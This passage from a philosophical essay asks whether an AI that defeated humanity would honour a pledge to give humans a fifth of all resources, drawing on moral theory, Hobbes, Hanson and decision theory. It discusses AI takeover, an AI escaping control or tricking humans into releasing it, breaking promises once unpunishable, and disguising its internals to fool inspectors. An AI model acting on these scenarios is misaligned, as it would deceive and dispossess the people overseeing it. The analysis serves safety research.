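4. Its ground for claiming this right is simply that it is an agent with purposes. Humans are agents with purposes too, so it must accept that they have the same right.

Gewirth concluded that agents must respect the freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect. They must also help people who can't secure these goods, if they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. An AI victor that took all the farmland and let people starve would clearly violate this principle. Gewirth counted broken promises among the things that damage well-being, but the AI has broken none. His argument would give people a right to what they need in order to act, whether or not anyone had signed a pledge, and this might be more than a fifth or less.

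The third step is doubtful. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) reconstructs the reasoning behind it. If the AI denied that others ought to leave it alone, it would have to accept that they may interfere, and so that it is acceptable for it to lack freedom and well-being. This seems to contradict its judgment that it must have them. But a sailor who must have calm weather to reach port doesn't think storms ought to stay away, or that they have permission to come. She plans around them. An AI could likewise guard its power supply without holding any opinion about what humans ought to do.

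The fourth step has a similar problem. A chess player has to protect her king because losing it would lose her the game. By the same reasoning, her opponent has to protect his, and she can accept this without having any reason to help him. A defender of Gewirth can answer that claiming a right is different from needing something, and that anyone who claims a right just because they are an agent has to grant it to other agents. That seems correct, but it helps only if the AI has to claim a right.

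Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant, argues that a reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. When the agent decides that a goal is worth pursuing, it treats its own capacity to choose goals as the source of the goal's value. She concludes that the agent must value its own capacity to choose and, because agents can share reasons, the same capacity in others. An AI that accepted this argument could not treat humans merely as means to its goals. But another AI might deny that choosing a goal makes it valuable, or might pursue goals without any view about where their value comes from.

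### Agents with no reason to share

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, denied that people can have reasons unconnected with anything they care about. He used a story by Henry James in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking about what he already wants would lead him to enlist. His family would still say that there is a reason for him to enlist. Williams thought that such claims are probably all false. He argued that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and that it can do so only if it engages the person's motives.

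On this view, an AI can still be wrong about its reasons. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol, even if he thinks it is gin. Williams also counted loyalties, emotional reactions and ways of judging things among a person's motives, and thought reflection could add new ones. An AI that had learned from human writing might care a little about fairness, alongside the goals that brought it into conflict with its makers. It would then have some reason to share, though perhaps much stronger reasons not to.

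On Williams's view, the AI would have no reason to share if nothing it cared about could lead it to. It might still have a duty to share, since Williams left open whether someone who ought to do something always has a reason to do it. Anyone who thinks a duty always comes with a reason must either reject his view or accept that this AI has no duty to share.

Sharon Street takes a similar view of all values. She agrees with Korsgaard that an agent's reasons depend on its own point of view, but denies that valuing things commits an agent to any particular moral conclusion. One of her examples is a perfectly consistent Caligula who has his facts right and wants above all to torture people for fun. Street accepts that he has reason to torture them. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they reject the theory. Street can reply that everyone else has excellent reason to stop him, but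 nobody could stop an AI that had overpowered everyone else.

### Would a more intelligent AI want to do what is right?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave reasons not to assume that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also work out what it ought to do and then do it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A brilliant AI could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are.

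The orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if some beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) calls this a major philosophical objection, and finds it particularly powerful when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, because a sufficiently intelligent AI might then discover those facts and act on them. *The Domain of Orthogonality* similarly argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals. Bostrom had tried to allow for this possibility by suggesting that an AI could be superb at planning but lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts, or that it could have other desires strong enough to override its moral motivation.

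Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for skill at achieving a given goal, but they deny that this skill alone would let an AI escape human control. They think escape would require general intelligence, which includes the human ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. They imagine a superhuman player of the board game Go. They find it arbitrary for people who worry about AI to suppose that this player could realise it might win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone, but could never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

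Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the AI could consider the idea that keeping promises is better and reject it. To an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "leading to more wins", and keeping a promise doesn't lead to more wins, all else being equal. If "better" means something else, the AI could agree that keeping promises is better and still not care. It could also ask whether to change its goals, but it would have to judge by its current goals, which would usually favour keeping those goals.

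Häggström admits that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have stable goals of this kind. The assumption would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels such an agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

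Müller and Cannon are right that humans sometimes revise their goals on moral grounds, but this shows only that intelligence and moral reflection can go together. The orthogonality thesis has a similar limit. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that an intelligent AI could have hostile goals from the claim that it is likely to, and objects to using arguments for the first as support for the second. The thesis doesn't settle what goals an AI victor would have, because those would depend on how people had built and trained it.

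Even an AI that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might not give humans the pledged 20%. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if morality required maximising pleasure. Such an AI would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best candidates. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and about a hundred billion other galaxies go to producing pleasure. By that standard, a fifth of everything would be far too much to reserve for humans, and a conscientious AI might refuse to follow the pledge for moral reasons.

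## The view that an AI could have only practical reasons to comply

On the most sceptical view, the pledge could affect an AI victor only if complying served the AI's goals. Some sceptics think the AI would have no duties at all, while others think it would have duties that made no difference to what it did. Both groups expect it to compare handing over the 20% with keeping it, and to choose whichever serves its goals better.

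### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes wrote the classic statement of this view in order to reject it. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole argues that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits the person who breaks it. The Foole is thinking especially of a prize, such as a kingdom, that would let its winner ignore "the power of other men".

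Hobbes replied that nobody can survive without allies, and nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks it reasonable to cheat them. A cheat might still prosper, but only through other people's mistakes, which he can't count on. Hobbes thought the same about rebels who win a crown. They had no good reason to expect success, and others learn from their example to rebel.

This reply assumes that people are roughly equal in power. Earlier in *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. An AI still competing for power might need allies too, so Hobbes's argument would give it a reason to comply. An AI that had already won would have no such reason, because it would be in the position the Foole described, which Hobbes thought nobody could reasonably expect to reach.

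The AI's case is also easier to make than that of the Foole, who defended breaking one's own covenants. Hobbes defined injustice as failing to perform a covenant, so by his definition an AI that never made one does nothing unjust when it keeps everything.

A century later, David Hume, in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, described a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but makes an exception whenever he could profit from cheating without doing society much harm. Hume admitted that such a man would be hard to convince. He observed that knaves tend to give in to some temptation and ruin their reputations. Even those who succeed, he thought, give up their peace of mind and their good opinion of themselves for "worthless toys and gewgaws". An AI victor has no use for a reputation among people it has defeated. If it doesn't care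 about having a clear conscience either, it loses nothing it wants by cheating, and it may value the gains that Hume thought worthless.

Elsewhere in the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to make humans feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would not owe them justice. After an AI takeover, humans would be in the position of the weak creatures, and they could not assume that the AI had any humanity in Hume's sense.

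### When nobody can punish the AI

Hobbes did not expect people to keep agreements out of goodwill. He writes that "covenants without the sword are merely words" (modernised text, Early Modern Texts). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument about AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down, which offers them a large fraction of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Once it is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for keeping everything, and it has other uses for the resources. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it would have no practical reason to keep its promise. They also doubt that it would value keeping promises for their own sake.

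An AI victor that never signed the pledge would have even less reason to pay than the young AI, because its refusal wouldn't show future trading partners that it breaks its word, as the young AI's would.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the young AI's position to the last round of a game. People who expect to deal with each other again have reason to cooperate, because each can retaliate later, but this reason disappears when one side becomes too strong to fear retaliation. For example, Europeans drove some Native American tribes off land that treaties had left to them, once those tribes could no longer resist. In the eighteenth century the East India Company, a British trading company, offered to help Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler, but the company was soon effectively ruling Bengal itself.

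But Yudkowsky and Soares add that in some other cases a European faction mostly kept its treaties, and some of those tribes still exist. They also note that many rulers have generously rewarded their supporters, even foreign ones. The kept treaties are weak evidence about AI, because human honour may explain why they were kept, and an AI might have no honour.

The broken treaties aren't clear evidence either, since breaking them may not have benefited the government. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees and others from their treaty lands made it much harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously, which worsened a series of costly wars. Assadi attributes the broken treaties to racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out. If he is right, Jackson's government acted as if it were in the last round of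 a repeated game, even though it still had to deal with other tribes.

Assadi's best example of total dispossession benefiting the conquerors is Tasmania, where British colonists had far better technology than the islanders and found no authorities to negotiate with. An AI that defeated humanity would find many human authorities to negotiate with, but it might need nothing from them.

### How much risk would justify giving up 20%

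Suppose an AI victor values every unit of resources equally, and complying with the pledge would mean giving up 20% of everything. If ignoring the pledge carries a 1% chance of losing half of everything, the expected loss is only 0.5%, so the AI ignores it. The AI would comply if the pledge required less than 0.5%. If it required one part in a billion, for example, the expected loss from refusing would be five million times the amount given up by complying.

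An AI with logarithmic utility would be more cautious, because it would care more about avoiding very large losses. The table shows how the answer changes with the AI's preferences and the size of the punishment, assuming that sharing removes the risk completely.

| What the AI could lose by not sharing | Most it would give up to remove a 1% risk, if it values units equally | Risk that would justify giving up 20%, if it values units equally | Most it would give up to remove a 1% risk, with logarithmic utility | Risk that would justify giving up 20%, with logarithmic utility |
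|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 0.5% | 40% | 0.7% | 32% |
| 90% of everything | 0.9% | 22% | 2.3% | 10% |
| All but 1 unit in 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 8.8% | 2.4% |

An AI that values every unit equally would never give up 20% of them to avoid a punishment with less than a 20% chance, however severe. A cautious AI might do so even if the chance were 2.4%. It's therefore hard to predict what an AI victor would do without knowing how cautious it is, even if everyone agrees on how much danger it faces. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would probably be closer to the first kind, since it would value its ten-billionth paperclip as much as its first.

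A danger gives the AI a practical reason to share only if sharing would remove it. If hostile aliens would attack whether or not the AI shared, the threat of attack is no reason to share. The AI also has no practical reason to share more than is needed to remove the danger. If handing over 1% would be enough, handing over the other 19% would make it no safer. Many practical arguments for treating humans well fail to support the pledge because the AI could satisfy them by sharing far less than a fifth of everything.

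### Would an AI spare Earth's sunlight?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument, made by some people optimistic about AI, that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's resources. He points out that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to let that light through. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault can easily afford but won't necessarily send.

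Humans might offer to pay for Earth's sunlight with their work, but a superintelligence could probably do more with the sunlight than humans could offer in return. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't make trade more profitable than taking the other side's land. After cars arrived, people sent horses to glue factories because the horses' work was not always worth the hay they ate.

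Yudkowsky says he is only refuting the claim that an AI would spare Earth because the solar system is large. He is right that losing little by sparing people is not in itself a reason to spare them. But if the loss is small enough, almost any reason will outweigh it. By the earlier calculation, an AI that valued every unit of resources equally would give up Earth's sunlight to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of losing half of everything.

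However, risks this small could also count against sparing humans. If humans left alive had a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival AI that took half of everything, the AI's expected loss from that risk would be about a thousand times its loss from giving up the sunlight. The AI might be able to stop them with few resources, but it would have to keep watching them. Whether sparing humans benefits the AI therefore depends on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

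Even if the optimists are right about sunlight, the pledge would require a share more than 400 million times as large. The dispute matters more for the earlier model's assumption that the losers survive an AI takeover with 1 unit each, because they might not have even that if Yudkowsky is right about what an indifferent AI would do.

### Hanson's argument that AIs would keep the law

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares humans in a world of vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need neighbours who respect property, even if those neighbours don't share their values. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots kept the peace with them using the same law they used among themselves.

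In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson gives practical reasons why powerful robots might not change the law to take humans' savings. He points out that most people could already do this to retirees, or to any other small group, and don't. It would be hard to organise, and it would make the next such attack easier, so everyone would have to worry about being in the next group. If short people killed all the tall people, for example, blond people might be next. This fear best protects a group that is well integrated into society, because its members would hear about the plan early and have friends on the other side. Hanson therefore expects peace only if robots gain power gradually and live under the same institutions as humans. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he also recommends making the division between humans and robots less prominent than other divisions.

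Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, explains why this could work even among agents with no sympathy for each other. She describes law as a very large group's commitment to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who tries to organise a majority against a minority risks punishment before the majority has formed. But an agent more powerful than everyone else combined already has its majority, so it "need not worry about the law". An AI victor that controls most resources may be such an agent.

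Assadi agrees that an AI that could defeat everyone by itself would have no practical reason not to take everything, but his argument is about a world with many AIs. He points out that the other 49 states could amend the Constitution and seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would be safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%.

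In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Daniel Filan objected that AIs could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing, so working AIs would have no reason to fear being next. Assadi replied that newer AIs will make obsolete today's AIs, which will then want to keep their savings. He added that if AIs could avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves, perhaps humans could too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can record how they trained an AI and can inspect its workings far more easily than a brain's.

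Assadi's reply is strong if AIs expect to become obsolete and cannot guarantee each other's safety, but weaker if they can make reliable agreements that leave humans out. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that superhuman AIs could inspect each other's internal workings, jointly train a successor, or share custody of their systems. AIs that could do this might credibly agree to take human property and then stop. Assadi doubts that they could trust each other completely, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside and one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built system. Grace gives another reason to worry. If the line between humans and AIs is very clear, AIs might see an attack on humans as a special case that sets no precedent for attacks on other AIs.

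Hanson's argument would apply to a group of AIs that had taken control together, since each would have to worry about the others. It would give them a reason to let humans keep their homes, land and shares, but that reason would be just as strong without a sharing pledge. The argument would support honoring the 20% pledge only if the AIs had come to treat it as part of the law that also protected them.

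### Barnett's case for a negotiated settlement

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects humans and AIs to bargain rather than fight. In a discussion of Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he pointed out that war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both can usually do better by agreeing on a division that reflects how a war would probably go. Economists' models of war do not require the two sides to have similar values or equal power. Barnett accepts that war with AIs is possible but doesn't think it is the default outcome.

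Under this argument, the share humans get depends on how much the AI would expect to lose by fighting them. Suppose an AI that values every unit of resources equally has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of all resources. It would expect to end up with about 94% of the total by fighting, so it would give up at most 6% to avoid a war. It would give up 20% only if its chance of winning were below about 84%. Once it has won, it no longer has a war to avoid, so it loses this reason to give humans a share.

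The two sides could also fail to agree, even if a deal would benefit both. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of an AI that thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and humans who think they have a 50% chance. With the same 5% destruction, the humans would demand at least 47.5%, far more than the AI would give. The participant also thought humans would struggle to get any assurance that an AI would not dispossess them once it was stronger, because they would consume far more than they produced. Societies have often dispossessed such people, as communist governments did with landlords.

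Even if Barnett is right, the AI would be complying with its own settlement, not with the humans' pledge. But the pledge could influence the settlement. If both sides would prefer any share between 10% and 25% to a war, they still have to agree on a number. If many governments had already accepted 20%, that would be an obvious choice. The pledge might also keep human powers from making separate deals with the AI, which would make those powers harder to defeat. Both effects would have to occur before the AI won.

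### Aliens, simulators and other possible observers

An AI that had defeated humanity might still worry about powerful agents it hasn't encountered. Chakrabarti (2025) collects many appeals of this kind in *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter asking future AIs to spare humanity. The letter updates a 2023 one by James D. Miller, Häggström and two others. Chakrabarti concedes that the attempt is probably quixotic.

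Some of the appeals are about hidden dangers on Earth. The AI's designers might have built safeguards it cannot detect, as an army may fake a retreat to lure its enemy into a trap. Another AI loyal to humans might be in hiding. Others are about dangers beyond Earth. Aliens might judge the AI by how it treated its creators, or the whole world might be a simulation that tests whether the AI is safe to release. The AI might also lose control of distant systems it had built, because signals can't travel faster than light. It would then want those systems to follow a norm against destroying one's creators.

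Chakrabarti also suggests that humans might prove useful in ways the AI hasn't thought of. Killing them and recreating them later would take a lot of resources, so it may be better to keep them alive. Like the sunlight argument, this one is stronger because the AI would give up little by sparing humans.

These possibilities could also give an AI reason not to be generous. A simulator might be looking for ruthless AIs, and aliens might dislike humans or see a generous AI as an easy target. Killing humans is harder to undo than sparing them, which gives a cautious AI some reason to wait before killing them. But it can wait without giving anyone 20%, since humans need only a tiny fraction of that to survive.

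An AI would give up so little by sparing Earth that it might do so merely for show. Giving up a fifth of everything would be stronger evidence of generosity, so an AI that badly needed to impress observers might give a lot. But it would have little reason to follow the pledge in particular, because aliens who wanted to know whether it kept its promises would learn almost nothing from how it treated a promise it never made.

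### Which practical reasons depend on the pledge?

| Practical reason | Would it exist without the pledge? | What it gives the AI reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Humans may be useful later | Yes | Keep humans and their environment in existence |
| AIs want their own property to be safe | Yes | Leave humans what they already own |
| War with humans would be costly | Yes, but the pledge may affect the terms | Offer a share that reflects human strength |
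| Aliens or simulators may be watching | Yes, unless they care about the pledge itself | Avoid killing humans, and perhaps be generous |
| The AI wants its own creations to spare it | Yes | Set an example by sparing its creators |
| Other powers will punish a winner that gives less than 20% | No | Hand over 20% |

Other powers could use the pledge to decide when to act together against an AI. Suppose several of them, human or AI, survive an AI's victory, and would have an even chance of taking half of what it has if they all attacked. If the AI were certain they would attack unless it shared, its expected loss from refusing would be 25%, so it would hand over 20%. But each of them might attack only if it expected the others to do the same. Without an agreed threshold, they might argue about whether 3% was enough, or wait for someone else to attack first.

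A pledge could solve this problem by telling everyone what the winner must hand over and when to act if it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pledge raises the chance of a joint attack on an AI that refuses from 30% to 90%. The AI's expected loss from refusing would rise from 7.5% to 22.5%, so it would comply. It would start to comply once the chance of an attack reached 80%. A pledge could therefore change an AI's behaviour without placing it under any obligation.

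The other powers would also need a reason to punish the AI. Under a pledge that gives losing AIs nothing, they have no stake in enforcing it. The revised pledge would give them one by granting every loser a share. Even then, the victor might pay the strongest of them to stay out of the fight, which would cost it less than paying everyone. The victor might also be too strong for all of them together, in which case nobody could enforce the pledge.

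An AI that shared only because it feared an attack would stop sharing as soon as the danger passed. The signatories would therefore do better to demand their 20% early, while other powers could still threaten the AI, than to accept a promise of regular payments.

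## Whether decision theory gives a non-party reason to keep the pledge

On the sceptical view, an AI that has won considers only what it would gain from then on by sharing. Some decision theorists think this is a mistake even for a purely selfish agent. They argue that it can be rational to give something in return for a benefit one has already received, even if nobody can enforce it. If they are right, the winning AI might have a practical reason to share with people who could no longer reward or punish it.

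### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a man is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

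According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will have the best effects. Once the man is in the city, the driver has already rescued him, so paying has no good effects for him and he keeps the money. But if he knows himself well, he knows in the desert that he won't pay, so his promise is a lie, and the driver will probably detect it and leave. On average, someone who would refuse to pay loses $990,000, while someone who would pay loses about $11,000, mostly because of the 1% chance that the driver wrongly takes him for a liar.

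Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose instead, treats a decision as the result of a calculation. The agent chooses the result that would be best, counting everything that depends on it. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a driver who predicts accurately has already worked through the man's reasoning. If it ends in "pay", she will have predicted that and rescued him, so he pays. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares this kind of prediction to judging people by their reputation, though here the man may never deal with anyone again.

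Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same answer in a different way. The agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Before the man meets the driver, the best policy is to pay if rescued.

These theories do not treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers will then get cancer more often, but giving up smoking won't help, because the lesion isn't caused by a prediction of what anyone will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that these people may as well smoke.

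Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the driver rewards people who will later act irrationally. Some accept that the man should bind himself to pay if he can, but say that he has no reason to pay if he arrives in the city unbound. Functional decision theory also has a technical problem. It asks what would be true if a calculation had a different result, which is a little like asking what would follow if 6,288 plus 1,048 were 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to answer such questions.

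They also point out that an agent following causal decision theory would want to become one that pays, since future drivers would then rescue it. But it would have no reason to make itself pay for rescues that had already happened. An AI that changed itself this way only after humans had released it might therefore keep its later bargains but give nothing in return for its release.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

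The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, partly as an answer to Hobbes's Foole. He compared two kinds of self-interested people. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever there is something to gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people who are likely to keep theirs, even when there is something to gain by breaking one. If others can tell the two apart reasonably often, they will make agreements with the constrained maximiser and avoid the other, so the constrained maximiser ends up better off.

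Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that later makes one act irrationally. A man might gain by becoming someone who carries out disastrous threats, because people would then give in to him, but carrying out such a threat would still be foolish. Even if Gauthier can answer this, his argument supports restraint only towards people who respond to that restraint, because a constrained maximiser gains nothing from being trustworthy if everyone would treat it the same way regardless.

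### When sharing pays

The hitchhiker has a reason to pay only because the driver's earlier choice depends on what he will do later. If the driver rescued everyone she met, even a follower of functional decision theory would keep the $1,000.

The same is true of an AI that humans are deciding whether to release. Suppose that it will take control of everything once it is free, and that it values every unit of resources equally. Humans release it with probability 0.9 if it would share 20% with them, and with probability 0.5 if it would keep everything. It can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of all resources if it would share and 0.5 if it wouldn't, so it shares. But if humans would release it with probability 0.9 either way, it can expect 0.72 by sharing and 0.9 by keeping everything, so it keeps everything.

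In general, an AI of this kind gains by sharing a fraction *s* only if an AI that keeps everything has less than (1 − *s*) times a sharing AI's chance of release. In the example, an AI that keeps everything would need to have less than a 72% chance of release. Humans can make mistakes, but they have to tell the two kinds of AI apart fairly well.

An AI with logarithmic utility would be easier to persuade. If it has 10,000 units when it wins and 1 unit when humans keep it locked up, it will share as long as sharing raises its chance of release from about 88% to 90%. An AI that follows causal decision theory will keep everything in all these cases, because humans have already released it by the time it decides.

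### The pledge and the missing driver

The United States and China have good reason to sign the original pledge even if an AI victor would ignore it. They would therefore sign regardless of what they expected an AI to do, so an AI that kept the pledge would not be reciprocating anything.

The AI's existence probably doesn't depend on its later conduct either. Developers build AI systems to make a profit and keep up with rivals. If they would have built and released this one whether or not it would share, they are like a driver who rescues everyone. If the AI escaped, nobody chose to release it.

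Nate Soares argues that many people misunderstand functional decision theory in thinking that agents who follow it like to cooperate. Such agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. His simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If the other player is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects, because the rock will "cooperate" regardless. Humans who release an AI without being able to tell what it will do are much like the rock in this respect.

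Soares allows one kind of exception. Suppose that a tenth of the players are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. An agent would then do better by cooperating with rocks too. But he doubts that the universe contains enough players who would reward this. They would have to offer an AI more than the half of the universe it could gain by cheating the humans who released it.

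Soares then considers humans who do have a choice. They study an AI in a sealed computer and estimate a 50% chance that it will give them half the universe. They release it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than what they would get from the next AI. Soares thinks they will get nothing. They would have made the same guess about a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so this AI can keep everything without having reduced its chance of release. Their decision about *this* AI has to depend on what it will actually do, and releasing friendly AIs more often than hostile ones isn't enough.

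An AI that could gain from a deal would have a reason to make its mind easy to read, but an even stronger reason to make it only look that way. Soares suggests it could include parts that humans would dismiss as harmless clutter but a more capable being would understand. It could then cheat humans and still be trusted by anyone able to see what it was doing. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else.

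Humans would also have to describe what they wanted in terms the AI couldn't twist. A rival AI might offer it a better deal, for example by asking for 10% where humans asked for 20%. Soares also thinks a superintelligence would be far more likely to trick its way out than to bargain.

His argument is convincing if humans can't predict what a superintelligence will do, but decision theory doesn't show that they can't. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, replies that humans may find ways to make an AI reveal what it knows, which would expose attempts to fool them. That would help, but humans would need to know what the AI will choose after it has become far more intelligent, and the young AI they question may not know. It might sincerely expect to share and be wrong about what it will later want.

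### Programs that can prove what others will do

Some computer programs can meet the dependence condition exactly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. Earlier researchers had designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This is safe but fragile, because adding a meaningless comment to one copy's code would make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

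Barasz and colleagues describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound. But it isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

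A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If there were a proof of X, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each would then cooperate, so X would be true.
3. The formal system can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove X itself.

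Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes another program, which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. Two copies of this program also cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which also checks that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it exploits the unconditional cooperator, just as Soares's agent exploits the rock. Barasz and colleagues don't think this is unkind. They compare the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus that happens not to make its host seriously ill, since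 nobody thinks the host owes it to the virus to infect friends.

These results show that agents can have a selfish reason to cooperate without future dealings or an outside enforcer, but not that humans and a superintelligence could cooperate this way. Barasz and colleagues stress that the programs exchange their source code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. They also say that the results have no direct implications for people, who cannot read each other nearly as well, and that even applying them to governments wouldn't be straightforward.

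A human who signs the original pledge isn't acting like FairBot, because signing doesn't involve checking anything about the AI. Two superintelligences that could read each other might cooperate the way FairBot does and leave humans out.

### Creating the missing dependence

The signatories would have to offer something the AI wanted, and withhold it from any AI that would keep everything. The revised pledge offers a losing AI 1,000 units but doesn't include that condition. The table shows what happens if the powers add it. As before, the AI has an even chance of winning and logarithmic utility.

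| What the powers would do for a losing AI | Value of the AI's prospects if it would share after winning | Value if it would keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| Give it nothing | about 89 units | 100 units |
| Give it 1,000 units in any case | about 2,828 | about 3,162 |
| Give it 1,000 units only if it would have shared | about 2,828 | 100 |

Only the last offer gives the AI a reason to share. That reason depends on the pledge, and it might apply even to an AI that never replied to the offer. An AI that valued every unit equally would still do better by keeping everything.

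The reason is also weaker than the hitchhiker's in one respect, because the hitchhiker has actually been rescued, whereas an AI that has won never receives the loser's share. It would be keeping the pledge in return for what humans would have done if it had lost. An updateless AI would keep it, because it judges the policy as it would have before the contest, but an AI that counts only benefits it has actually received would not.

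Some people hope that updateless reasoning goes further. If an AI chose its policy as though it didn't yet know which agent it would be, it might choose to share with everyone, much as people would in Rawls's original position. But people who favour updateless reasoning disagree about how much of its knowledge an agent should set aside. An AI that wants paperclips can ignore that it has won and still judge every policy by how many paperclips it would produce. It would need another reason to ignore what it wants.

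Even with the right offer, the signatories would need to be able to predict the AI's conduct and be willing to act on the prediction. They would have to refuse to release an AI they predicted would keep everything, even if it could make them rich and a rival was about to release its own. The AI would also have to know that they would refuse.

Rivals outside the pledge could easily remove the AI's reason to share. In the earlier example, humans release a sharing AI 90% of the time and an AI that keeps everything 50% of the time. Suppose someone outside the pledge has a copy of the AI and a 60% chance of releasing it if the signatories don't. The overall chance of release rises to 96% for a sharing AI and 80% for one that keeps everything. The AI can then expect 0.768 of all resources by sharing and 0.8 by keeping everything, so it no longer shares. To prevent this, the signatories would need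 to include nearly everyone able to release the AI.

Soares adds that anyone able to predict an AI this well could probably build one that wanted to share, so they would not need the bargain.

### Would the argument also rule out tiny shares?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts Soares's argument against large shares but not against tiny ones. He thinks a misaligned AI might well use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of living humans.

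Shares this small are much easier to justify, because an AI would give up a billionth of everything if doing so raised its chance of release by only about a billionth. Even humans who barely understood the AI might make its release depend that much on whether it would give up the share. Soares replies that a superintelligence could examine what humans had checked before releasing it and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place. He thinks its remaining doubt could fall below one in 10²⁴, about the chance of guessing eighty coin tosses in a row. It's hard to be confident that any mind could be so sure about why people made a decision. But when the dependence is that weak, human confusion could also make a treacherous AI slightly *more* likely to be released.

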